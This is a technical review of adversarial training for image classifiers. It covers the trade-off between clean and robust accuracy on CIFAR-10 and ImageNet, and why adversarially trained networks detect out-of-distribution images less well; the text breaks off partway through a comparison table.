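In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a small problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. An example is $p$ = 95%, $d$ = 100 and $\eta$ = 0.3.

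A single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 keeps the mean at 0.3 but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the average has the wrong sign only when chance moves it by three standard deviations:

$$\Pr\left[\mathcal{N}(0.3,\ 0.1^2) > 0\right] \approx 99.9\%$$

A classifier that uses the average therefore beats one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

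Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. Shifting each weak feature by 0.6 against the label moves its mean in the label's direction from 0.3 to −0.3, and the accuracy of the average drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature keeps its sign, because moving +1 by 0.6 still leaves it positive. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points.

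Combining the two sources of information does not avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. With $p$ = 95% and clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 19%. Counting examples shows where this comes from:

1. Among 1,000 examples, the strong feature is wrong on about 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features on at least 40 of those 50.
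2. The attacker reverses the weak features of the other 950. These now look exactly like unmodified examples of the opposite class whose strong feature happens to be wrong.
3. On examples that look like this, the classifier follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, which now gives the wrong label. At most 190 of the 950 survive.
4. In the 50 examples whose strong feature was already wrong, nothing points to the correct label any more, and a classifier that has used up its 10 mistakes gets them all wrong.

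Robust accuracy can be at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and at most 95% when clean accuracy is 95%. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 76 points. More data would not raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to MNIST digits to see whether real images behave like this. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels below a correlation threshold. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding the other pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results support the mechanism on digits, but they do not show how much of a deep network's loss of clean accuracy on photographs comes from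 fragile features.

People recognise photographs well and tiny changes do not fool them, which suggests that robust features are enough for accurate classification. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

### Two parts of the robust error

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training with an adjustable weight β, comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

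$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of images it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so a permitted change can move them across it. In practice, the boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. A wide residual network trained with TRADES at β = 6 had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61% on CIFAR-10, so its natural error was 15.08% and its boundary error was 28.31%.

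The training loss has one term for each part. In its common form, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measuring the change in output probabilities, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and $f_\theta$ gives the network's probabilities. The second term contains no label. A network that gave the same output for every image would have no penalty at all, and a very large β pushes the solution in that direction.

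Zhang, Yu and colleagues illustrate the extremes with points spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% with or without an attack. As β grows, the classifier trained by TRADES shifts from the first to the second.

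On CIFAR-10 the movement is gradual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, at ten values of β and attacked it with 20 PGD steps. Six of the ten results show the pattern:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
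| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

As β increases, robust accuracy gains steadily less for each point of clean accuracy lost. The gain is about four points between β = 0.1 and β = 1, but less than half a point between β = 3 and β = 5. On MNIST, the same increase in β, from 0.1 to 5, lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%, so the loss of clean accuracy depends strongly on the images.

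The fall in clean accuracy also depends on the network. At β = 1, the wide residual network reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, both higher than the ResNet-18's. Changing β trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy within a given network, but using a larger network can improve both.

The split is only a way of counting errors and does not explain why the curve exists. Both errors could be zero if the classes were far enough apart.

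### Are the classes too close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart they are. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance. If every such distance is greater than 2ε, the regions an attacker can reach from two different classes never overlap. The measurements, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, were:

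| Dataset | Separation needed at the usual budget (2ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of its classes) | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 54 levels out of 255 in at least one colour value. The usual perturbation budget of 8 levels requires a separation of only 16. The equivalent figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

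Yang and colleagues used this separation to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Their argument considers a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class, when classes are at least $2r$ apart. An unmodified image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. A change smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so its label stays the same.

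They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to these datasets. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the two classes overlap because the weak features follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit. The classes in the benchmark image datasets do not overlap in this way.

The argument is sound, but its classifier has to know the full extent of each class, which no one can determine from 50,000 training images. Separation is also a weak test, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of 3,072 colour values, whatever they show. If someone labelled the CIFAR-10 photographs at random, the classes would still be well separated apart from near-duplicates, yet nobody could predict the label of a new image. So the measurements rule out overlapping classes as the reason for the loss, but they don't show whether the features a network can learn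 from a limited number of images are robust.

### Too few images

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of unmodified training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, its accuracy was 83.51% on unmodified images and 43.51% on attacked ones. The network had thus learned a function that was accurate and robust on its training images but generalised poorly to new ones. An ordinary network fitted its training images perfectly and classified 93.81% of test images correctly.

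Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES at β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network reached 96.66% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network with dropout reached 86.43% clean accuracy, more than seven points below the ordinary network.

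There is a theoretical reason to expect robust learning to need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round, normally distributed clouds in $d$ dimensions. They chose the noise level so that one labelled example was enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. To reach 99% under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, a learner needs a number of examples that grows like

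$$n \sim \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

and no learning algorithm can do much better than this. The learner sets one weight per input value, and each weight contains some noise. On an unmodified image, the effects of this noise mostly cancel across thousands of values. An attacker can make them add up by moving every value in the direction that its weight makes harmful. More examples average the noise out of the weights and leave the attacker less to exploit.

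For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but the constants are unknown, so this doesn't necessarily mean 55 times more data. The result is also about robust accuracy, so it does not by itself explain why accuracy falls on unmodified images.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse. Suppose a linear model has three weights, and the true values of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example reveals the third weight. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0.

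If we now add a correct example with inputs (1, 1, 0) and target 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight moves closer to its true value, but the second, which was right before, is now off by 0.5. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Adversarial training likewise adds correct examples that lie only near the training images, and fitting them can distort the model elsewhere. With enough data the distortion disappears, because the data then determine every weight.

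The proposed remedy is robust self-training, which uses images without labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the loss in clean accuracy for linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs and tested each network, always a WideResNet-28-10, against a 20-step attack of size 8/255.

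| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD adversarial training | None | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | None | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| PGD adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra images also improved the ordinary network, so the accuracy lost to a defence should be measured against an ordinary network trained with the same images. Measured this way, the loss from PGD training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the loss from TRADES fell from 11.2 to 6.7. Adding ten times as many images as CIFAR-10 has for training therefore removed about two fifths of the loss. The labels guessed in step 2 are sometimes wrong, so the same number of correctly labelled images might have removed more.

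Evidence is mixed on whether more training data reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more of the labelled training set. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many. The title of *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) raises a similar possibility. These findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, if the attacker is weak, the gap grows and then shrinks as data increases. If the attacker is strong enough to change the true class, the gap never closes in that analysis.

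### Needlessly wide margins

Adversarial training may also widen the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, more than robustness requires. Robustness at a budget ε needs a margin of just over ε. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) reported in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* that adversarial training widens the margin too far in some directions, which hurts accuracy. For example, if the boundary moves too far from the cat images, some dog images end up on the wrong side.

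Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a third term to the TRADES loss. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who use HAT in their own detector, write it as

$$\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta \max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y})$$

The trainer finds the harmful change $\delta$ as in TRADES, then doubles it to make a helper example, $\tilde{x} = x + 2\delta$, which can lie outside the perturbation budget. The helper label $\tilde{y}$ is the class that a separate, ordinarily trained network assigns to $x+\delta$. If $x$ is a cat and that network classifies $x+\delta$ as a dog, the new term trains the robust network to output "dog" at $x+2\delta$. The TRADES term still trains it to output "cat" at $x+\delta$, so the boundary between the classes should fall between those two points.

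The gain looks real but small. The code page for *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (HAT), by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, lists a clean accuracy of 84.90% and a robust accuracy of 49.08% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained without extra data. The TRADES ResNet-18 at β = 2 had nearly the same clean accuracy, 85.22%, but a lower robust accuracy, 48.22%, even under the weaker PGD attack. HAT's clean accuracy is still about eight points below the 93.02% that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for an ordinary ResNet-18, so the wide margins that HAT corrects account for only part of the loss.

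Training against a larger budget than the one used for testing can give a model more margin than it needs and lower its clean accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of the ReBAT method on a small network. Raising the training budget to 10/255 partway through training lowered the best clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, while AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

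### How far the gap has narrowed

In July 2026 Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024, with ordinary networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 is MeanSparse, from Amini and colleagues, which modifies the features of an already trained WideResNet-94-16. Its clean accuracy is 93.6% and its robust accuracy 75.28%, so under the TRADES split its natural error is 6.4% and its boundary error 18.3%. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of about 41%, measured with a weaker attack. Both errors have fallen. If robustness and accuracy traded off at a fixed rate, one of them should have grown.

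Better training objectives alone account for little of the improvement. RPAT++, a method from the 2025 paper on failure cases, reached 82.63% clean and 51.00% robust accuracy on a small network without extra data. It has higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy than HAT's ResNet-18.

More images and larger networks have made a bigger difference. With the same additional real photographs, HAT reached 89.02% clean and 57.67% robust accuracy on the small PreActResNet-18, and 91.30% and 62.50% on the larger WideResNet-28-10. Synthetic images were at first a weaker substitute for real ones, but newer image generators have closed that gap. Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10 8/255 perturbation (test)* lists DM-AT, which trains on images from a better diffusion model, at 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, also on a WideResNet-28-10.

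Another approach combines the outputs of an unchanged robust network and an ordinary one. The ordinary network corrects the robust network's mistakes on unmodified images, while the robust network limits the effect of attacks that fool the ordinary one. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* lists such a mixture, built with adaptive smoothing, at 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 classifier, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
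|---|---|---|
| RPAT++, small network, no extra images | 82.63 | 51.00 |
| HAT, small network, no extra images | 84.90 | 49.08 |
| HAT, WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images | 88.16 | 60.97 |
| HAT, WideResNet-28-10, extra real images | 91.30 | 62.50 |
| DM-AT, WideResNet-28-10, newer synthetic images | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 75.28 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ordinary and robust networks mixed | 95.23 | 68.06 |

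The mixture is 1.6 points more accurate than MeanSparse and 7.2 points less robust, but the two use different robust networks, so the difference is not due to mixing alone. HyperAI also lists a network with random internal choices at 82.6% robust accuracy. Most of AutoAttack's methods follow gradients, which randomness can make misleading, so that figure is not a reliable record.

The amount of accuracy that robust models still lose depends on the comparison. MeanSparse is 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which scores 99.5% but has a different architecture. DM-AT's WideResNet-28-10 is only 3.6 points below the ordinary version, which scores 96.0%. An ordinary network trained with DM-AT's synthetic images might score higher than that, so the true loss could be somewhat larger. Bunzel found ordinary networks with the same architecture for 41 CIFAR-10 entries, and the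 average loss across those entries is 7.9 points. With the smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the average loss is 4.0 points across nine entries.

Clean accuracy still falls substantially on harder datasets. On ImageNet at 4/255, the most robust entry has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, and robust networks average 8.5 points lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture. One entry beats its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, but Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies for many ImageNet architectures from an older training recipe, which makes the robust networks look better by comparison.

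On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy falls by an average of 14.0 points across ten exact matches. The most robust entry has 75.13% clean accuracy and 44.78% robust accuracy. Bunzel puts its clean accuracy 20.21 points below that of a similar ordinary network, but this figure is too high because it uses the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 images per class instead of 5,000. A larger loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 therefore fits the data explanation. It also fits the fragile-features explanation, since telling 100 classes apart may depend on finer details that an attacker can change. Training ordinary and robust networks on the same growing set of images would help distinguish the two explanations. If the gap in clean accuracy levelled off well above zero, fragile features would be the more likely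 cause of the remaining gap.

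## Why does adversarial training weaken detection?

Adversarially trained networks misclassify familiar images more often, and confidence-based detectors often mistake misclassified images for unfamiliar ones. The networks are also less confident, with smaller differences between their logits, and their features separate familiar from unfamiliar images less clearly. On ImageNet, the extra misclassifications explain at most about half of the loss in detection, and probably much less. Lower confidence alone explains none of it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Most of the loss probably comes from changes in the features and logits, which researchers have only partly measured.

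### More mistakes on familiar images

A misclassified image often lies near the boundary between two classes. The network splits the probability between them, so the MSP is low, as it often is for an image of an unfamiliar class.

The effect on AUROC follows from its definition. The network classifies a random ID image correctly with probability $a$, its clean accuracy, and wrongly with probability $1-a$. Therefore

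$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a \cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The first AUROC on the right-hand side compares only the correctly classified ID images with the OOD images, and the second compares only the misclassified ID images with them. The equation is exact for any detector, as long as accuracy and AUROC are measured on the same ID images.

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) measured detection separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. They trained 396 classifiers, most of them on partly wrong labels, and ran 20 detectors on each. The median AUROC of MSP on misclassified images was about 50%, so MSP typically could not distinguish them from OOD images. MSP did hardly any better on the mistakes of more accurate classifiers, whose overall AUROC was higher mainly because they made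 fewer mistakes.

Krumpl and colleagues applied the same split to their 56 ImageNet networks, and the table gives the averages for three detectors. GRAM measures the correlations between features at several depths of the network and compares them with those found in the training images. The last column uses the equation to estimate how much AUROC would fall if only accuracy changed, dropping from the control's 75.90% to the 54.55% of the network trained at 8/255.

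| Detector | AUROC, correct ID images against OOD (%) | AUROC, misclassified ID images against OOD (%) | Estimated fall in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 4.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 | 1.1 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 0.0 |

For MSP, the calculation is

$$0.7590 \times 90.72 + 0.2410 \times 67.70 \approx 85.2$$

$$0.5455 \times 90.72 + 0.4545 \times 67.70 \approx 80.3$$

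These figures are only illustrative, because the two AUROCs are averages over networks trained in very different ways. If MSP performed at chance on misclassified images, as in the label-noise study, the estimated fall would be 8.7 points instead of 4.9.

Krumpl and colleagues report that AUROC fell by an average of 18.3 points across all 21 detectors, but they show the fall for MSP only in a plot. Averaged over detectors, AUROC is about 10 points lower on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, so a loss of 21.35 points of accuracy would lower AUROC by about 2.1 points, roughly an eighth of the observed fall.

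Misclassification cannot explain the whole fall in AUROC, even under the most favourable assumptions. Suppose the detectors ranked every image the control network classified correctly above every OOD image, giving an AUROC of 100% on those images. To produce the control's mean AUROC of 88.90%, their AUROC on misclassified images would have to be 53.9%. With those two values, an accuracy of 54.55% gives an AUROC of 79.1%, a fall of 9.8 points. Other causes must therefore account for at least 8.5 of the 18.3 points.

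The equation only divides up the loss. If a network changed its label for an image but kept the same detection score, AUROC would not change. The estimates therefore assume that newly misclassified images score as low as the images the network already got wrong.

Another cause is that strong adversarial training makes it harder to tell OOD images even from familiar images that the network classifies correctly. Krumpl and colleagues found direct evidence of this. Even when they counted only correctly classified images, detection was worse in the less accurate networks, most of which were adversarially trained. Across the study, the AUROC for correctly classified images had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the AUROC for all images.

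Mistakes can matter more for FPR95, which depends on the lowest-scoring ID images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the error of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 4.8% to 12.7%. If all misclassified images score below all correctly classified ones, a detector that accepts 95% of ID images can reject all the ordinary network's mistakes. But it must accept about three fifths of the robust network's mistakes, along with any OOD images that score at least as high. This effect may explain some of the steep rises in FPR95 that Song and colleagues found with confidence-based detectors on this architecture.

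Whether this part of the loss matters depends on what the detector is for. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* that a detector should also reject misclassified images, since acting on a wrong label is risky too. They compared MSP with GradNorm, a detector based on the size of the network's gradients, on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. MSP's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when they counted all ID images, but 16.55% better when they counted only correctly classified ones. A robust network that misclassifies 45% of ID images would still be a poor choice, because even a perfect detector of mistakes would have to reject all of those images.

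### How well accuracy predicts detection

If mistakes were the main problem, a more accurate robust network should also be a much better detector. The best evidence for a close link between accuracy and detection comes from Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks on some of a dataset's classes, such as six of CIFAR-10's ten, and tested whether the networks could detect the rest. Across several small datasets and three methods, accuracy and AUROC had a linear correlation of 0.95.

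Some of that correlation probably reflects dataset difficulty, since handwritten digits are easier than small photographs both to classify and to detect. But when Vaze and colleagues improved a single network's training on one dataset, with longer schedules and stronger augmentation, AUROC rose along with accuracy. On ImageNet, the correlation across different architectures was 0.88 for unfamiliar classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99.

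Vaze and colleagues explain the link between accuracy and detection through calibration. With unlimited data, the network that minimises the cross-entropy loss is perfectly calibrated. A more accurate network should be better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a more reliable sign that its prediction is wrong. However, calibration concerns only images from the training distribution, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10 and still label every house number "truck" with 99% confidence.

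Humblot-Renaux and colleagues offer the simpler explanation from the AUROC equation, that misclassified images make up less of the test as accuracy rises. This fits their finding that the correlation between accuracy and detection was strongest for MSP and generally weaker for detectors that use earlier parts of the network. They also found that different kinds of labelling error could leave accuracy about the same but affect detection differently. Errors spread at random over all images harmed detection most, so detection did not depend only on the number of mistakes.

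The correlation between accuracy and detection is much weaker when the architecture stays the same. Among Krumpl and colleagues' ResNet-50s, it was 0.38 for networks up to the baseline's accuracy, −0.08 for more accurate ones and 0.04 overall. The networks that Vaze and colleagues compared differed in size as well as accuracy, and greater size may have improved both accuracy and detection.

Regaining lost accuracy should therefore improve a robust network's detection somewhat, especially with MSP. By the estimate above, recovering all 21 points of accuracy lost at 8/255 would raise MSP's AUROC by only about five points, unless the scores also improved in other ways.

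### Low confidence

The robust networks in RobustBench are much less well calibrated than an ordinary one. Croce and colleagues report an average calibration error of 21% for the ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10, with a worst case of 70%, against 4% for the ordinary network. Most were underconfident, meaning that their accuracy was higher than their confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, a 2022 comparison of robust and non-robust versions of the same models, also links robustness to lower confidence.

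Underconfidence can be a practical problem, for example if a user acts only on predictions with at least 90% confidence. But it does not by itself affect AUROC, because shrinking all the scores together leaves their order unchanged.

Shrinking the logits is slightly different from shrinking the scores, because it can change the order of MSP values when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has logits of 5, 4.5 and −5 and another has 5, 3.7 and 3.7. Their MSP values are 0.62 and 0.65, so the second image scores higher. If we halve all the logits, the values become 0.56 and 0.49, and the first image scores higher. The order changes because the second image has two plausible alternatives to its top class, and both gain probability as the logits shrink.

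This effect seems to be small. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, chosen to improve detection on a separate set of OOD images. This improved detection by a statistically significant amount, but too little to matter in practice. They trained their networks on noisy labels rather than adversarial examples, so the effect could be larger in robust networks.

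Dividing the logits by a temperature below one raises confidence. Croce and colleagues used this to correct the robust networks' calibration, which considerably reduced the difference from the ordinary network but did not eliminate it. The robust networks must therefore differ in more than the overall scale of their logits.

On ImageNet, calibration also did not worsen steadily as detection declined. It got worse only at larger perturbation budgets, with an error of 13.28% at 8/255. Across the adversarially trained networks, calibration error and AUROC had a correlation of −0.33, which is too weak to suggest that poor calibration is the main cause of weaker detection.

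### Smaller and reordered logit gaps

The logit gap is the difference between the highest logit and the next highest. One might expect a robust network to have a large gap, since an attacker has to close it to change the label. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) found the opposite on MNIST: adversarial training made the gaps smaller. The reason is that robustness also depends on how fast the logits change with the pixels. For small perturbations, the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns class $y$ into class $j$ is approximately

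$$\varepsilon_{\min} \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\left\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\right\|_1}$$

The denominator is the sum, over all pixel values, of how strongly each one affects the gap. If an ordinary network has a gap of 10 and a denominator of 1,000, an attacker has to change each pixel value by 0.01. A robust network with a gap of only 2 but a denominator of 50 withstands four times the perturbation, because the attacker has to change each value by 0.04.

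Smaller gaps harm detection only if the difference between the mean ID and OOD scores shrinks proportionally more than the spread of the scores. For example, if ID scores have a mean of 10, OOD scores have a mean of 4, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, AUROC is about 98%. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged. But if the means fall to 5 and 2 while the standard deviations remain at 2, the two groups overlap more and AUROC drops to about 86%.

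Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that the gaps shrink unevenly. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. In the robust networks, many gaps were close to zero and few were larger than five, whereas the ordinary networks had larger gaps spread almost symmetrically around their mean. Their mathematical analysis also predicts that adversarial perturbations affect large gaps more than small ones. Familiar images usually have larger gaps, so this could bring their scores closer to those of unfamiliar images, although the analysis does not cover OOD images.

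Adversarial training also changed which images received high confidence. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images in each class by confidence and counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the maximum possible. Between ordinary and robust networks, 11.8% of images differed by that much, a substantial change given that two unrelated rankings would give 25%. Between robust networks that differed only in their random seed, the figure was about 1.1%, so chance variation does not explain the change.

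The robust networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, while the ordinary networks were confident about a wider range of pictures. This could make OOD images with plain backgrounds, such as MNIST digits, harder to detect. But it can't be the main explanation, because in Song and colleagues' experiments ODIN's performance fell about as much on the varied photographs of VOC12 as on MNIST.

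These rankings include only familiar images, so they show that adversarial training reorders scores, but not whether it ranks unfamiliar images higher. Krumpl and colleagues plotted the highest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images together, but only for the baseline and three networks whose training mixed images or used other strong regularisation. In those three networks, the logits covered a narrower range and the two groups overlapped more than in the baseline. With the highest logit as the score, FPR95 on iNaturalist was 30.62% for the baseline and 77.52% for the network trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe.

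### Overlapping features

Song and colleagues attribute the decline in detection to the network's features. They plotted the features from the last convolutional layer of an ordinary and a robust network using t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the OOD images in the ordinary network but overlapped considerably with them in the robust one.

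The plots make the idea plausible, but t-SNE is weak evidence of how much features overlap. It reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so groups that are separate in the full space can overlap in the plot. It also distorts the groups' relative sizes and the distances between them, and the plot can change with the settings used. One plot per network can't show how large these effects are.

The Mahalanobis results of Song and colleagues are stronger evidence, because that detector uses the network's features, not its confidence. It got much worse on photographs from VOC12 and ImageNet but not on digits or noise, so the overlap seems to depend on the type of image. The features that remain after adversarial training may be enough to tell digits and noise from CIFAR-10 images, but not to tell other photographs from them.

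This would fit the idea, from Tsipras and colleagues, that robust networks do not use features that are useful but fragile. If some of those features also distinguish familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, the detector loses information it needs. Adversarial training does not require this loss, because it trains the network to treat images within the perturbation budget alike, and photographs of different things are normally much further apart than that. Any overlap must therefore be a side effect of the features the network learns.

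The ImageNet results suggest a milder effect, because detection worsened much less with the nearest-neighbour score than with MSP and GEN. If the features of familiar and unfamiliar images had become thoroughly mixed, the nearest-neighbour score should have done badly too. Perhaps the last layer, which turns features into logits, loses some of the separation that the features still contain. Differences between the datasets or detectors could also explain why the Mahalanobis score did so much worse on CIFAR-10.

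Changes to the features can harm detection even when accuracy improves. Krumpl and colleagues also measured the features of the four networks whose logits they had plotted. The TorchVision 2 network had the highest accuracy, but its features varied far less than the baseline's, and its share of features close to zero was more than a hundred times larger. ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large features before computing the score, had an FPR95 on iNaturalist of 16.75% with the baseline and 88.55% with this network. None of the four networks was adversarially trained, so it is unclear whether adversarial training compresses features in the same way.

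Adversarial training produces a sharp loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights can greatly increase the loss. According to *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), this makes it harder for training to converge and leaves the network with worse features for computing detection scores. The paper's defence smooths the landscape during training. It is designed to detect OOD images under attack, so better results there would not by themselves show that sharpness weakens detection on unmodified images.

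The results for GRAM suggest that some of the lost information survives in earlier layers. Across Krumpl and colleagues' networks, its AUROC averaged only 1.74 points lower than on the baseline, and it distinguished OOD images equally well from correctly classified and misclassified ID images. But this stability may not extend to other architectures. In the label-noise study, GRAM did well with a ResNet-18 but often scored below 50% with a compact transformer and with MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention.

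## Do results on SVHN and LSUN carry over to other datasets?

Results on SVHN and LSUN are a poor guide to other datasets. A network trained with TRADES detects unfamiliar images less well than an ordinary network on all six OOD sets that the OpenOOD benchmark pairs with CIFAR-10, so the direction of the effect carries over. But the size of the gap varies widely, from about 12 points of AUROC on SVHN to 42 on MNIST. SVHN and one common version of LSUN also differ from CIFAR-10 in their pixel statistics, so a detector can do well on them without recognising anything in the picture.

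### One score on six datasets

The six sets are CIFAR-100, SVHN, Textures, MNIST, TinyImageNet (small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes) and Places365 (scenes). In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) ran a range of detectors on OpenOOD's ordinary ResNet-18. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the same sets to test a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. Both groups report the GEN score on unmodified images.

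| OOD images | Ordinary network, AUROC (%) | TRADES network, AUROC (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.21 | 71.74 | −15.47 |
| TinyImageNet | 89.20 | 76.95 | −12.25 |
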